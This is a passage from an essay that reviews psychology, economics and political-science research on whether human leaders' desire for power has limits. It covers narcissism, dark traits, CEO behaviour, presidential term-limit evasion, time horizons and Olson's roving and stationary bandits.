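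The calculation holds only if the trait and the scores for rising both follow a bell curve, and the relationship between them is equally strong at every level, including the very top, where there is little data. Selection must also happen in a single round, and a correlation that comes largely from students' discussions must also apply to careers.

Real politicians usually pass through several rounds of selection, which could select for narcissism much more strongly than a single round would. Suppose a career consists of six contests in a row and one candidate in ten wins each, so that one in a million wins all six. If narcissism has a correlation of 0.16 with success in every contest, and luck and all other factors are independent from one contest to the next, the final winners will average about 1.6 standard deviations above the mean in narcissism, or around the 95th percentile. A single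 contest with the same one-in-a-million odds would put them only at about the 79th percentile. The repeated contests have a larger effect because narcissism is the only factor that carries over from one to the next.

Assuming six independent contests probably favors the theory too much. Skill and connections also carry over from one contest to the next, which leaves less for narcissism to explain. Narcissists also seem to lose their appeal as people get to know them, as rivals and allies do over the years. But voters may never get past a first impression, since most of them see a candidate only on a screen.

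Rulers who seize power may be even more extreme. An army officer planning a coup needs some loyal colleagues, but he doesn't need to be popular with the public. He may also have to be willing to have people shot, which might deter someone with an ordinary amount of guilt. Studies of student discussion groups don't measure how strongly coups favour callous people, so the 67th percentile is no reason to feel reassured about dictators.

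### Kinds of ambition

The trait studies mostly look at how ambitious people are, but what an ambitious person wants also matters. In *Ambition and Politics* (1966), the political scientist Joseph Schlesinger divided politicians' ambitions into discrete, static and progressive. A politician with discrete ambition wants to hold a particular office for a limited time and then leave, like a pharmacist who serves one term on the county council to get a bridge repaired. One with static ambition wants to make a career of their current office, and one with progressive ambition wants a higher office.

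A mayor with static ambition might fight hard for re-election every four years. A journalist covering her campaigns would probably call her power-hungry, and she might outscore most members of parliament on a dominance questionnaire. Yet she would turn down a safe seat in the capital if her party offered her one. She has enough power, at least of that kind, so she fails the test of appetite despite her high score.

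Progressive ambition, the desire for higher office, looks more like unbounded maximizing, but at any given election most members of the US House of Representatives run for their own seats again instead of trying for the Senate. David Rohde (1979) assumed that almost any member would accept a higher office if it involved no risk or sacrifice. He explained members' choices by the value of the higher office, the chance of winning it and what they would have to give up.

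For example, suppose a congresswoman assigns a utility of 1 to her House seat, 2 to a Senate seat and 0 to losing office. She would accept the Senate seat if someone handed it to her, because she values it more. But to run for it, she has to give up her House seat and spend a year campaigning, and the campaign lowers her utility by 0.1. With a 30% chance of winning, running has an expected utility of 0.3 × 2 − 0.1 = 0.5. If her House seat is safe, staying has a utility of 1, so she stays. She would run only if her chance of winning were above 55%.

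Now suppose her House seat becomes unsafe and she has only a 60% chance of keeping it. Staying is worth 0.6, and she will run for the Senate if her chance of winning is above 35%. She wants the same things as before, though newspapers might report that she had grown more ambitious. So we can't measure how much a politician wants power by counting how often she tries for a higher post.

Her behaviour fits someone who weighs downsides, whether or not her wants have a limit. The Senate might be the last office she would ever want. But she could also have unlimited wants, like the square-root ruler, who always wanted another province and still refused a risky war.

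A member may decide not to run for higher office because she would miss her children during a long campaign, which is an internal limit, or because voters would probably reject her, which is an external one. Rohde's assumption, if true, suggests that voters are the main obstacle for many members, at least on the way to the next office up.

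## Does gaining power satisfy the wish for it?

If a congresswoman stays in the House because a Senate race is too risky, her choice doesn't show whether a Senate seat would satisfy her. Researchers could find out only by changing how much power a person has and then measuring how much more she wants. Social psychologists have tried this on a small scale, and economists have measured how much people will pay for power. The results seem to conflict, partly because the two groups study different kinds of power.

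### Independence and influence

A position of power usually gives its holder both control over others, which psychologists call influence or social power, and freedom from others' control, which they call autonomy or personal power. The owner of a restaurant, for example, can tell the cooks what to make, and nobody can tell her when to close for the summer.

Lammers, Stoker and colleagues (2016), in *To Have Control Over or to Be Free From Others?*, studied whether people want power to influence others or to be free from others' influence. They ran nine experimental and correlational studies in Europe, the United States and India. Experiencing power as autonomy, but not as influence, predicted how much people wanted it. Gaining autonomy also reduced people's desire for power, while gaining influence did not.

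A simple explanation for the last result is that influence may not have satisfied people because they mainly wanted autonomy. Lammers and colleagues favour this explanation, concluding that people want power to control their own fate and not to be master over others. If so, the result doesn't show that the appetite for influence has no limit, just as a man who is still thirsty after eating a loaf of bread doesn't show that he could never have enough bread.

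Two of the nine studies in Leach, Weick and Lammers's *Does Influence Beget Autonomy?* recruited 205 Americans and 181 Indians through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do short online tasks for pay. Participants recalled an occasion when they had or lacked one of the two kinds of power. Because they only remembered having power and didn't gain any, we can learn little from these two experiments about what people want after a real gain.

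An earlier pair of experiments gave people some actual control. Van Dijke and Poppe (2006), in *Striving for personal power as a basis for social power dynamics*, had each participant do a decision-making task with a simulated partner, and separately varied how much control each had over the other's decisions. When participants could change these amounts, most made themselves less dependent on the partner. They didn't increase their own control over the partner, and those who were already far more powerful gave up some of that control. The results were similar in a second experiment, in which the partner's decisions conflicted with the participant's.

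Giving up power is stronger evidence that the wish for it has a limit than declining to buy more. An unbounded maximizer of influence would have kept all of it, however far ahead he was. But participants had little to gain from controlling a stranger's answers, whereas a party leader who gives up control over candidate lists loses something he can use next year. Participants may also have given up power because they thought a lopsided arrangement was unfair.

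Other experiments suggest that control over others and control over one's own life can partly replace each other. In *Power and choice*, Botti, Inesi and colleagues (2011) proposed that both satisfy a broader need for control. In one of their six experiments (described in the Association for Psychological Science's *It's All About Control*), participants read about a boss or an employee and imagined being in that role. They could then buy ice cream or eyeglasses from a shop with three options or one with fifteen. Those who had imagined being the employee were more willing to drive further or wait longer for the bigger shop. In other experiments, people who lacked choice expressed a greater desire for a powerful position.

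The experiments in *Power and Choice* also found that once people had either power or choice, adding the other did little more to satisfy them. Because the experiments tested a second source of control rather than more power, they don't show that power itself has diminishing returns, though they are sometimes described that way. A clerk who can choose her own projects may care less about becoming a manager, but it doesn't follow that a manager will care less about becoming a director.

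### Paying for power

In economics experiments, however, a large minority of participants pay for influence over strangers even when it brings them no money or extra freedom.

In *Preferences for Power*, Pikulina and Tergiman (2017) designed a game for pairs of players. The active player can either accept $12.30 for each of them or give up to $2 of her own money for the right to set the other player's pay anywhere from nothing to $16.30. If she pays $1 and sets the other player's pay at $9, she may have enjoyed making the decision, or she may have wanted him to end up with exactly $9.

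The second part of the game distinguishes between these explanations. The same player chooses between two fixed outcomes, $11.30 for herself and $9 for him, or $12.30 each. If she gave up the dollar earlier because she cared about his getting $9, she should give it up again. Taking the $12.30 would mean that she had paid for the act of choosing.

About 28% of participants followed this second pattern. They gave up more than a tenth of their possible earnings to set the other player's pay, but nothing to bring about the same result without that power. Another 47% behaved as if they cared only about their own money. The preference for power almost disappeared when the recipient was a charity, or when paying only let a computer pick the other player's earnings at random. So these participants seem to have wanted to decide for themselves what another person got, which is much closer to what rulers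 do than simply having more options to choose from.

Gomez-Martinez and Herz (2025), in *Who wants Power?*, tested the same idea on 1,800 people in six countries. Each participant first made ten choices about how to divide points between two strangers. These were meant to find two divisions that she liked equally, such as 2,000 points each and a split of 3,000 and about 1,200. She could then pay to choose between these divisions for two new strangers, or let someone else choose. Since she liked both divisions equally, any money she paid to make the choice herself was for the power itself.

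The researchers found such a pair of divisions for 1,514 participants, of whom 41.4% paid to keep the decision, 39.8% would pay nothing either way, and 18.8% would pay to avoid it. Those who paid to keep it gave up 8.2% of their money on average. People with a stronger taste for power put less weight on equality and were more favourable toward strong leaders and army rule. If such people are also more likely to seek office, voters will be choosing from an unrepresentative group, but none of the participants were running for office.

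These findings contradict Lammers and colleagues less than they seem to. Gomez-Martinez and Herz deliberately removed autonomy from the decision so they could detect a taste for influence even in people who care far more about being free. They say their study can't compare the strength of this taste with people's other reasons for wanting power. Averaged over all participants, including those who would pay to avoid the decision, influence was worth 2.5% of a participant's money.

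### The second and third step

The price someone will pay for power measures how much she values that particular gain, not how much she would want the next one. Suppose an experimenter offers three equal steps of power, one after another, and three buyers all value the first at $1.50.

| Buyer | Value of first, second and third steps | Steps bought at $1 each | Steps taken if free |
|---|---|---|---|
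| Has enough after one step | $1.50, $0, $0 | 1 | 1 |
| Wants each step less than the last | $1.50, $0.70, $0.40 | 1 | 3 |
| Wants every step equally | $1.50, $1.50, $1.50 | 3 | 3 |

An experimenter who sells only one step can't tell these people apart. Selling all three steps at $1 each identifies the third buyer, but the other two still look the same. To identify the person whose wish for power is satisfied, the experimenter has to offer the later steps for free.

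Gomez-Martinez and Herz test only the step from having no power to having some. They point out that in Pikulina and Tergiman's game, the active player always has some influence over her partner's pay and pays to increase it. Pikulina and Tergiman also ran a version in which the active player could set her partner's pay no higher than $12.30. Participants paid less for this smaller range, which suggests that they valued more power more highly. But the cap also removed every chance to be generous, which could explain the lower price.

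*The Allures of Power* (Gidseg, 2025) comes closest to testing further steps because participants choose how much power to buy. They can spend up to $2 out of $12.30, and every extra five cents widens the range within which they can change a partner's earnings. Suppose each dollar allows a change of up to $3 in either direction. A player who spends $1 and then raises her partner's pay by $1.50 could have done the same for 50 cents, so the other 50 cents bought options she never used.

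Participants often bought more power than they used. Many also spent just as much in a version where they controlled only their partner's points, which had no effect on anyone's earnings. Gidseg concludes that they liked having a wide range of options for its own sake. It made no difference whether the partner found out who had been in charge, so a desire for fame doesn't seem to explain the purchases. Some participants may have bought worthless control only because there was nothing else interesting to do in the laboratory game.

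Someone who enjoys having options she doesn't use might be closer to an unbounded maximizer than someone who wants power for a purpose. A mayor who wants a new bridge needs only enough power to build it, while one who enjoys knowing that she could build anything may always want a bigger budget. Gidseg's game can't show whether this desire ever runs out. A player who spends the full $2 has hit the experimenter's cap and might have spent more. One who stops at 80 cents may have had enough, or may want more but not at that price. Players also choose the whole amount at once and start again in the next round, so they never get used to having some power before deciding whether to buy more.

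The buyers also don't fit one type of personality. Gidseg classed 28% of participants as benevolent, because they never used their power to lower a partner's earnings, and 10% as malevolent, because they never used it to raise them. The largest group, 37%, raised earnings at some times and lowered them at others. More agreeable people tended to spend more on power. Wanting power over others therefore isn't the same as wanting to hurt them, at least when a few dollars are at stake.

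### Status and greed

Some of what looks like a desire for power may be a desire for status, meaning the respect, admiration and voluntary deference that people receive from others. A retired judge, for example, may have high status but almost no power. The review *Is the desire for status a fundamental human motive?* (2015) supports the view that it is, partly because people's self-esteem, well-being and health appear to depend on how much status others give them. But a fundamental desire can still have a limit, as the desire for sleep does.

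Status may be harder to get enough of than sleep because it depends on comparison. A violinist who becomes the best player in her town's orchestra might join a national one and find herself in the back row. If she wants to be better than the people around her, her success has left her unsatisfied again. If she only wants an audience that respects her playing, she could have been content to stay in the town. Someone who wants only to rank first could also be satisfied once he gets there, though he may then work hard to keep his place.

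Greed seems closer to an unlimited appetite, since we usually call people greedy when they keep wanting more than they have. Psychologists study it as a lasting trait called dispositional greed. *Is Greed a Double-Edged Sword?* cites research suggesting that people can be greedy for power and status as well as material goods, and argues that greedier people may want status partly because it helps them get other things.

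Even a perfect measure of greed would cover only part of what makes someone an unbounded maximizer. A salesman who wants a slightly bigger house every few years, and is never quite pleased with the one he has, may pass the test of appetite for his whole life. But he takes every August off, won't cheat his customers and never thinks of any way to get a bigger house except selling more. He fails the tests of priority and search, and he does little harm.

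### Do people high in dark traits differ?

Gaining autonomy could reduce the desire for power on average while increasing it in a minority of people. Suppose it lowers the desire by one point in ninety people and raises it by one point in ten others. The average falls by 0.8 points, so a researcher could correctly report that autonomy reduces the desire for power. But if people like the ten are more likely to win high office, we can learn very little about presidents from the average.

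No published study seems to have measured people's narcissism, Machiavellianism or psychopathy, given them power and then tested whether they wanted more. The closest evidence comes from questionnaires about status. Mahadevan and Jordan (2021), in *Desperately Seeking Status*, surveyed 676 people in two studies and distinguished grandiose narcissists, who are bold and immodest, from vulnerable ones, who are withdrawn and insecure. Both had a stronger than usual desire for status, but only the grandiose ones tended to believe that others already respected and admired them.

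*Climbing the Dark Ladder* (Mahadevan and Jordan, 2025) extended this to all three dark traits with another 591 people. Once the researchers controlled for how much people wanted to be liked and felt liked, those who scored high on these traits generally wanted status and felt that they had it. This is some evidence against satiation, because we might expect people who had satisfied their desire for status to report a weaker desire.

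But the questionnaire doesn't separate wanting more status from valuing the status one has. One of its statements is "I aspire, first and foremost, to be a person of importance and distinction". A surgeon at the top of her profession could agree because she wants a Nobel Prize, or because she has always wanted to be an important surgeon and intends to remain one. The surveys also measured everything at a single point in time, so they can't show whether anyone's desire rose or fell after a success.

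Hierometer theory, which Mahadevan and Jordan discuss, holds that narcissism tracks a person's rank. It predicts that people become more narcissistic and assertive when they gain status, and that they become less so and give way more when they lose it. If this is right, each victory could make a politician push harder for the next one, which is the opposite of satiation. Some of the narcissism we see in leaders would also be a result of their success. But people can become more assertive without wanting ever more status. A new minister, for example, may speak up in cabinet simply because people now listen.

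An experiment in *Cheating at the Top* assigned 141 participants to be either a manager or an assistant, then looked at how they responded to the role. It measured dominance rather than a dark trait. Among the managers, those with more dominant personalities enjoyed the role more and felt better suited to it. That might make them keener to keep such a role, but they had no chance to seek a higher one during the experiment.

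### From students to rulers

Most participants in these experiments are students or people recruited online, and the power they get lasts a few minutes and affects a few dollars or a stranger's score. A president can send people to war, and may have wanted the job for thirty years. Applying the results to presidents therefore means generalizing from people who probably differ from them in how much they want power, and who have never had much of it and so have had little chance to tire of it.

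The result on autonomy gives the most support to the view that power-seeking has an internal limit, because it suggests that people want power until they are free. Someone who resents her boss may stop wanting more power once she can open her own shop. A ruler who wants to be free of other people's control has a harder problem, because he depends on soldiers, tax collectors and foreign lenders. If he conquers a province to become more independent, he needs a governor for it, and the governor might rebel. He may never feel free enough to stop seeking power, even though his desire for freedom has a limit.

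Leach and colleagues provide some evidence that having influence over others does not necessarily bring autonomy. They combined new data from 298 students with data from 498 people in earlier experiments. Participants recalled an experience, such as controlling others or being controlled, and then rated how much influence and autonomy they had felt. People who remembered controlling others reported far more autonomy than those who remembered being controlled, a difference of about 1.4 standard deviations. But they reported no more than people who remembered going grocery shopping, and about 0.7 standard deviations less than people who remembered being free from others' control.

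In a separate survey of 266 students, the link between influence and autonomy was stronger among people with little power and tended to level off among those with more. Gaining influence may therefore help people escape being controlled but add little to their autonomy after that. The margins of error are wide, especially in the comparison with grocery shopping, and the students were remembering ordinary events. If the pattern extends to rulers, a ruler who seeks freedom through influence will get most of the benefit early. He could then stop because he notices that further gains don't help, or keep trying because he still doesn't feel free.

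These possibilities lead to different predictions about what would make him give up power. If he wants only to be free, he should accept a retirement in which he is rich, safe and answerable to nobody, if he believes the promise. If he enjoys deciding other people's fates, as a large minority of participants in the economic experiments seem to, he should refuse it, since he would have nobody left to command. But even a refusal wouldn't show that his wish for power is unlimited, because he might be content to keep the country he has.

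## What do leaders do once they have reached the top?

Few rulers are offered a safe and comfortable retirement, so we seldom learn whether they would take it. What leaders do in office is easier to observe. Some laws, prizes and constitutional deadlines have changed many leaders' circumstances in similar ways, and researchers have compared what those leaders did next.

### Empire-building and the quiet life

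Chief executives of large companies mostly manage other people's money. *Enjoying the Quiet Life?* (Bertrand and Mullainathan, 2003) cites a sample of large American firms in which 90% of chief executives owned less than 5% of the company. An executive who owns so little can use the firm to get what she wants while the shareholders bear nearly all the cost.

Economists disagree about what managers want. In models that William Baumol, Robin Marris and Oliver Williamson published between 1959 and 1964, managers want a bigger firm, so they expand it when nobody supervises them closely. This is called empire-building, and it is the closest thing in business to unbounded maximizing. John Hicks had suggested in 1935 that the best thing about a monopoly is the quiet life it allows. Managers who want a quiet life would use their freedom to avoid trouble.

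Bertrand and Mullainathan compared the two ideas using laws that made hostile takeovers harder. In a hostile takeover, an outsider buys control of a company against its managers' wishes. Managers who fear losing their jobs this way have a reason to look after shareholders. Between 1985 and 1991, 30 American states passed "business combination" laws, which made a buyer who acquired a large stake without the board's prior approval wait three to five years before merging with the company or selling its assets. Buyers often paid for a takeover by selling some of those assets, so the delay could make the deal impossible to finance.

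Each law applied to companies incorporated in the state that passed it, wherever their factories were. For example, a company incorporated in Delaware and another incorporated in California might each own a factory in New York. Both factories faced roughly the same local economy, so if they began to differ after Delaware passed its law in 1988, the law was a likely reason.

In the protected companies, wages rose by about 1% for production workers and 4% for white-collar staff. Managers closed fewer old plants but also opened fewer new ones. The two changes roughly cancelled out, so firm size showed no statistically significant change. Productivity and profitability fell. Empire-builders would have made their firms bigger, so Bertrand and Mullainathan concluded that managers may prefer to avoid the difficult decisions involved in closing old plants or opening new ones. Managers may also have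 raised wages to avoid conflict with workers.

These managers still cared about keeping their jobs. Companies that felt threatened by a takeover typically lobbied for the laws, and Greyhound's executives practically wrote the one in Arizona. An executive may work very hard to keep a position but much less hard to enlarge it, like the mayor who fights for re-election but turns down a seat in the capital.

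Some legal scholars doubt that state antitakeover laws gave managers much extra protection. Companies already had a stronger defence called a poison pill, which dilutes a hostile buyer's stake by giving new shares to all the other shareholders. In the mid-1980s, Delaware confirmed that poison pills were legal. Baker (2021) retested the effects of the state laws in *Do State Antitakeover Provisions Matter?*, using newer statistical methods because the usual ones can give misleading results when states pass laws in different years. He found little evidence that the laws consistently affected common measures of company behaviour and performance.

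If Baker is right, the managers never gained much freedom, so we can't use their behaviour to learn what free managers want. That would remove the best evidence for the quiet life without adding any for empire-building. But the dispute is not settled. Jonathan Karpoff and Michael Wittry, two finance professors whose work Baker re-examined, accept part of the legal criticism but maintain that the laws offered some extra protection.

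Giroud and Mueller (2009), in *Does Corporate Governance Matter in Competitive Industries?*, found that after the laws, firms performed worse and their wages and overhead costs rose, but only in industries with little competition. This fits the quiet-life theory, since a manager with strong competitors can't relax much even if she is safe from a takeover. But the finding depends on the same laws, so Baker's criticism applies to it too.

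Even if the original result holds, it describes the average manager. Suppose nine protected managers each cancel two new plants and a tenth builds eight extra ones. The group opens ten fewer plants, even though one member is an empire-builder. Opening a plant also takes effort and money, so a manager who decides not to build one might still accept one as a gift, just as the square-root ruler would accept a free province.

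### Awards, golf and control

Executives may also become harder to discipline when they become famous. *Superstar CEOs* (Malmendier and Tate, 2009) studied chief executives who won prestigious business awards. After winning, they performed worse than before and worse than similar executives who had not won. The second comparison is important because people tend to win awards after unusually good years, so a return to normal can look like a decline. The winners also earned more and spent more time on outside activities such as writing books and sitting on other companies' boards.

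The study is evidence that the winners didn't put the company above everything else, but it doesn't show that their desire for status had a limit. An executive who leaves the company to her deputies while she promotes her memoirs could still be maximizing fame. If fame was always her goal, running the company well was a way to win the award, and a book may now be a quicker way to become better known.

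Golf is harder to explain as an attempt to become famous. *FORE! An Analysis of CEO Shirking* (Biggerstaff, Cicero and Puckett, 2017) uses it to measure how much leisure executives take. According to Auburn University, where Cicero has worked, the researchers used the United States Golf Association's handicap records to count the rounds that chief executives of large and medium-sized American companies played from 2008 to 2012. The investment firm Alpha Architect (2014) reports that an early draft covered 363 executives.

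CEOs who played the most golf tended to run companies with lower operating performance and lower market value. Biggerstaff and his co-authors tested for other explanations and concluded that the shirking itself does harm. The abstract quoted in Improbable Research's *An analysis of CEO shirking (at the golf course)* (2016) defines frequent golfers as the top quarter, who played at least 22 rounds a year. If a round takes five hours, 22 rounds average about two hours a week. That can hardly explain much damage by itself, so heavy golf may be a sign that a CEO is neglecting the firm in other ways too.

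Executives also played more golf when their wealth depended less on the company's share price. Cicero's explanation is that such executives earn about the same and keep their jobs even if they spend a day on the course. If they put the company above everything else, they wouldn't play more because they lost less money by playing. They seem to weigh golf against money, which counts against the idea that either goal outranks all others. But the comparison is between different people, and keen golfers may choose jobs that come with less stock.

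Chief executives who shirked were more likely to lose their jobs if they were new or had more independent boards. Those with long tenures or less independent boards seemed to escape punishment. Here, pressure from other people makes leaders work harder instead of holding them back, and some leaders relax when it weakens. But the handicap records include only people who record their golf scores, so an executive who spends every weekend planning the next acquisition wouldn't appear in them.

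Even someone who never takes a day off can have conflicting ambitions. A company founder, for example, may have to choose between wealth and control. Suppose she owns 80% of a firm worth $5 million and runs it as she likes. An investor offers money and contacts that would raise its value to $100 million, but the deal would replace her as chief executive and reduce her share to 15%. If she cares only about money, she should accept, because her stake would rise from $4 million to $15 million.

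If a founder refuses to give up control for $15 million but would do so for $50 million, she values both wealth and control, and neither always comes first. A founder who refuses at any price chooses complete control of a small firm over a share in a much larger one. She gives up her best chance to build a large business, so she may be less of an unbounded maximizer of power than she seems.

### Presidents at the end of their terms

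Many constitutions allow a president only one or two terms, so we can see who tries to stay when the last term ends. Versteeg, Horley and colleagues (2020), in *The Law and Politics of Presidential Term Limit Evasion*, examined 234 cases in 106 countries in which a president's last permitted term was due to end between 2000 and August 2018. They found 60 attempts to get around the limit, 40 of which succeeded.

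Presidents therefore tried to stay in office in about 26% of the cases. Versteeg and colleagues found attempts by about a third of the presidents who reached the end of their terms, and by about half when they excluded the strongest democracies. None of the presidents simply ignored the constitution. The table gives the main method used in each attempt.

| Method | Attempts | Successes |
|---|---|---|
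| Amend the constitution | 40 | 25 |
| Write a new constitution and restart the count of terms | 5 | 5 |
| Get the courts to reinterpret the limit | 6 | 5 |
| Install a successor the president can control | 6 | 2 |
| Delay the election | 3 | 3 |
| Total | 60 | 40 |

Most of the failed attempts met widespread public resistance. In Burkina Faso and Paraguay, protesters burned the parliament buildings. Courts rarely helped to enforce the limits. Only Colombia's Constitutional Court stopped a president from staying in office, while courts played some part in 30% of the successful attempts. The constraints on these presidents were therefore mostly external, and came more from public resistance than from courts.

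When presidents sought to amend their term limits, all 16 amendments to abolish the limits passed, but 11 of the 15 that would have added a term failed. Versteeg and colleagues suggest that the strongest presidents try to abolish the limits, while weaker ones settle for a more moderate proposal. A president who asks for one more term may therefore want to rule for life just as much as one who abolishes the limit.

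It is also hard to know why presidents leave on time. Jerry Rawlings of Ghana admitted that he had wanted to stay but took no steps because he knew he would never succeed. An external limit stopped him, even though nobody had to remove him. Versteeg and colleagues reasonably don't count this as an attempt, so in their data he looks the same as a president who was tired of the job.

Others may leave because they expect to come back. Dixon and Landau (2020) argue in *Constitutional End Games* that would-be authoritarian presidents are more likely to obey a term limit if it requires only a temporary exit. Vladimir Putin gave up the Russian presidency in 2008, became prime minister under his ally Dmitry Medvedev, and returned as president in 2012. Someone who looked only at who was president might have concluded in 2008 that Putin had enough power, although he was still running the country.

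Presidents may also leave to enjoy retirement, to respect a democratic norm or to win recognition. The Ibrahim Prize, for example, goes only to African leaders who have served no longer than their constitutions allow. A president who leaves partly to win it values something besides office, though he may be exchanging one kind of status for another.

George Washington stepped down after two terms although the Constitution then set no limit, and later presidents followed his example until Franklin Roosevelt. José Eduardo dos Santos of Angola, whose term was due to end in 2002, stayed in office through repeated election delays, and a new constitution in 2010 made him eligible for two more terms. He served one and retired in 2017. Both men left when the law would have let them continue, but two examples don't show how common this is. We also don't know whether dos Santos no longer wanted to rule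 or could no longer count on his party's support.

The data also leave out kings and dictators who face no term limits. If the most power-hungry rulers prevent term limits from being adopted, a study of presidents with limits will underestimate how many leaders want to stay in power.

### Appetite and priority

Most of the evidence on executives concerns the test of priority. If the goal is the company's success or size, many executives fail this test, because they give up some of it for golf, outside activities or peace with their staff. The test of appetite is harder to apply to them, because nobody offered the protected managers a larger firm without their having to give something up for it.

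The 60 attempts to stay in office are better evidence of a large appetite for power. Álvaro Uribe of Colombia had the constitution changed to win a second term in 2006, then sought a third until the court stopped him in 2010. But another term extends a president's time in power without necessarily increasing that power. A president who seeks one may have static ambition, in Schlesinger's sense. He may also want to stay because leaving would be dangerous, which is a different motive from wanting more power.

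Even when presidents try hard to stay in office, we learn little about whether they value it above everything else. When Paul Biya of Cameroon removed his term limit in 2008, protests turned into riots and his government's use of force led to dozens of deaths. He evidently put staying in power above those people's lives. But because other people suffer most of the harm, a successful attempt rarely shows whether a president would also give up his own fortune or his family's safety to stay.

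## How far ahead do power-seeking leaders plan?

A president who rewrites the constitution to win another term is planning at least a few years ahead. A leader who passed all five tests for an unbounded maximizer would care how much power he had in forty years, and would give up some now to have more then. How far ahead a leader looks depends partly on his personality and partly on how long he expects to keep his position.

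### Measuring patience

Delay discounting is the tendency to value a reward less the longer the wait for it. *Delay Discounting and Narcissism* (Coleman, Oliver and colleagues, 2022) describes steep discounting as a bias toward smaller, sooner rewards over larger, later ones. The paper lists substance use, mood and personality disorders among the conditions that partly involve steep discounting.

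Researchers usually measure discounting with choices about money. West, Psederska and colleagues (2023), in *Identifying distinct profiles of impulsivity for the four facets of psychopathy*, gave participants 27 choices between a smaller sum now and a larger one after a delay of between a week and six months. They then estimated how steeply each person discounted, using the formula

V = A / (1 + kD)

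Here A is the delayed sum, D is the delay, V is what the sum is worth to the person today, and k is higher for less patient people. If we count the delay in days, someone with a k of 0.01 values $100 in 50 days at about $67 today, while someone with a k of 0.07 values it at about $22. The average k in this study was 0.07, but the participants were 479 Bulgarians, more than half of them former substance users.

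The formula also implies that people will abandon their own plans. Suppose a woman with a k of 0.02 can have either $60 in a year or $100 fifty days after that. Today the $60 is worth about $7 to her and the $100 about $11, so she plans to wait for the $100. When the year is up, she can have the $60 immediately and the $100 is worth only $50 to her, so she takes the $60. A finance minister who discounted like this might sincerely plan to save for a decade and still spend from the reserves every year.

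Impulsivity, or acting without much thought, is different from having a short time horizon. *Using rodent data to elucidate dopaminergic mechanisms of ADHD* reports that self-reported impulsivity is only weakly related to how steeply people discount delayed rewards. A man who blurts out insults in meetings may still pay into his pension every month. Many studies of the dark traits measure impulsivity, so they provide only indirect evidence about time horizons.

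### Three traits, three kinds of impatience

Psychopathy has the clearest link to impatience. West and colleagues used interviews to score participants on four parts of it: a manipulative and grandiose manner, a lack of empathy and remorse, an irresponsible lifestyle, and antisocial behaviour. People who discounted future rewards more steeply scored higher on all four. The standardized effects were small, between 0.11 and 0.15, after the researchers controlled for seven other measures of impulsivity. A tendency to act rashly when in a very good mood was more strongly linked to psychopathy, with effects between 0.25 and 0.38. If the same is true of rulers, a psychopathic one might be most reckless just after a victory.

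Jonason, Foster and colleagues (2017), in *The Dark Triad Traits from a Life History Perspective in Six Countries*, asked 1,032 students in Australia, Japan and Russia how much they considered distant consequences, for example whether they often did things that might not bring results for many years. Concern for the future correlated at −0.27 with psychopathy, −0.13 with Machiavellianism and 0.12 with narcissism. Together, the three traits explained about 10% of the differences between students in this concern, so they were a weak guide to whether a given student planned ahead.

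The result for narcissism is surprising because narcissists have a reputation for being impulsive. Vazire and Funder (2006), in *Impulsivity and the Self-Defeating Behavior of Narcissists*, pooled ten independent samples totaling 1,213 people and found a correlation of 0.34 between narcissism and impulsivity. They used this to explain why narcissists drive away the people whose admiration they want. An earlier theory treated narcissists' boasting as a deliberate strategy that fails because they are insensitive to other people's concerns. Vazire and Funder think that, at least some of the time, narcissists boast because they can't stop themselves.

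A narcissist could be impulsive and still care about the distant future. A prime minister, for example, might think constantly about his place in history and also pick a pointless fight with a journalist. But the link between narcissism and concern for the future isn't very reliable. It was positive among the Japanese students (0.16) and negative among the Australians (−0.13), although the Australian figure was not statistically significant by the researchers' standard.

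Jones and Paulhus (2011), in *The role of impulsivity in the Dark Triad of personality*, distinguished two kinds of impulsivity in samples of 142 students and 329 adults. Functional impulsivity includes enthusiasm and quick decisions, as when a shopkeeper takes a good lease before her competitors can. Dysfunctional impulsivity means getting into trouble by not thinking first. According to Kaufman's *The Dark Triad and Impulsivity* (2011), psychopathy was associated mainly with the dysfunctional kind and narcissism with the functional kind, while Machiavellianism was unrelated to either.

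Studies of Machiavellians suggest that they are about as patient as other people and don't have unusual foresight. Jones and Paulhus suggest that Machiavellians' moderate self-control lets them hold back from selfish acts that would backfire, and Mahadevan and Jordan list "planfulness" as a component of Machiavellianism. But someone who isn't impulsive may still have no plans beyond next week. Jonason and colleagues found that Machiavellians cared slightly less about the future than other people did, and that this difference disappeared once the researchers controlled for psychopathy.

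Few people in these samples held any real power, and those who later gain it are probably not typical. A callous man who is also very impatient may be in prison or out of work by thirty, while an equally callous but more patient man could spend twenty years rising through a political party. If careers filter people this way, psychopathic leaders will tend to plan further ahead than psychopathic students, so the correlations above may overstate how short-sighted callous leaders are.

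### Roving and stationary bandits

Even a very patient ruler has little reason to plan for years in which he expects to be dead or in exile. The economist Mancur Olson developed this idea in *Dictatorship, Democracy, and Development* (1993). A roving bandit takes everything a village has, because whatever he leaves will go to the next bandit. But if he can settle there and keep other thieves out, he does better by taking a share each year and leaving people enough to sow and trade with. He may pay for a road, since a richer village gives him more to tax.

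Olson used the term "stationary bandit" for a bandit who settles down to rule. He takes a smaller share now because he expects to collect again next year, not because he has become kinder or wants less. If he stops expecting that, he has a reason to seize whatever he can.

For example, suppose a ruler can either plunder his country, which brings in 200 once and ends all future revenue, or collect 30 in taxes this year and every year he stays in power. Next year's taxes are worth less to him than this year's for two reasons. He prefers to have money sooner, which we can represent with a discount factor: at 0.95, a coin next year is worth 95% of a coin today. He may also have lost power by then. If both the discount factor and his annual chance of survival stay constant,

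Value of taxing = 30 / (1 − discount factor × chance of survival)

| Discount factor | Annual chance of survival | Value of taxing | Value of plundering | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 0.95 | 308 | 200 | Tax |
| 0.95 | 0.80 | 125 | 200 | Plunder |
| 0.80 | 0.95 | 125 | 200 | Plunder |

The rulers in the first two rows have the same unlimited desire for revenue. The only difference is that one is less likely to survive, so he ruins his country while the other governs moderately. With a discount factor of 0.95, a ruler switches from taxing to plundering once his annual chance of survival falls below about 89%.

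The ruler in the third row is safe but impatient, and he behaves like the patient ruler who expects a coup. A historian who knew only that both had emptied the treasury couldn't tell which was impatient. One way to find out would be to make both rulers safer. The patient ruler would start to tax moderately, while the impatient one would keep plundering even if he were certain to survive, because taxing would then be worth only 150 to him.

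Moderation also depends on how much a ruler can take at once. The secure ruler in the first row would sell all his country's farmland to a foreign company for 400, because taxing is worth only 308 to him. So a stationary bandit's good behaviour is not evidence that he wants only a limited amount.

The example assumes that a ruler's choice doesn't affect how long he survives. But plundering might provoke a revolt, which would make it less attractive. It might also pay for a larger army. A ruler who fears his neighbours may strip the country this year to hire soldiers, then have too little left to tax next year to keep them.

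### Executives near retirement

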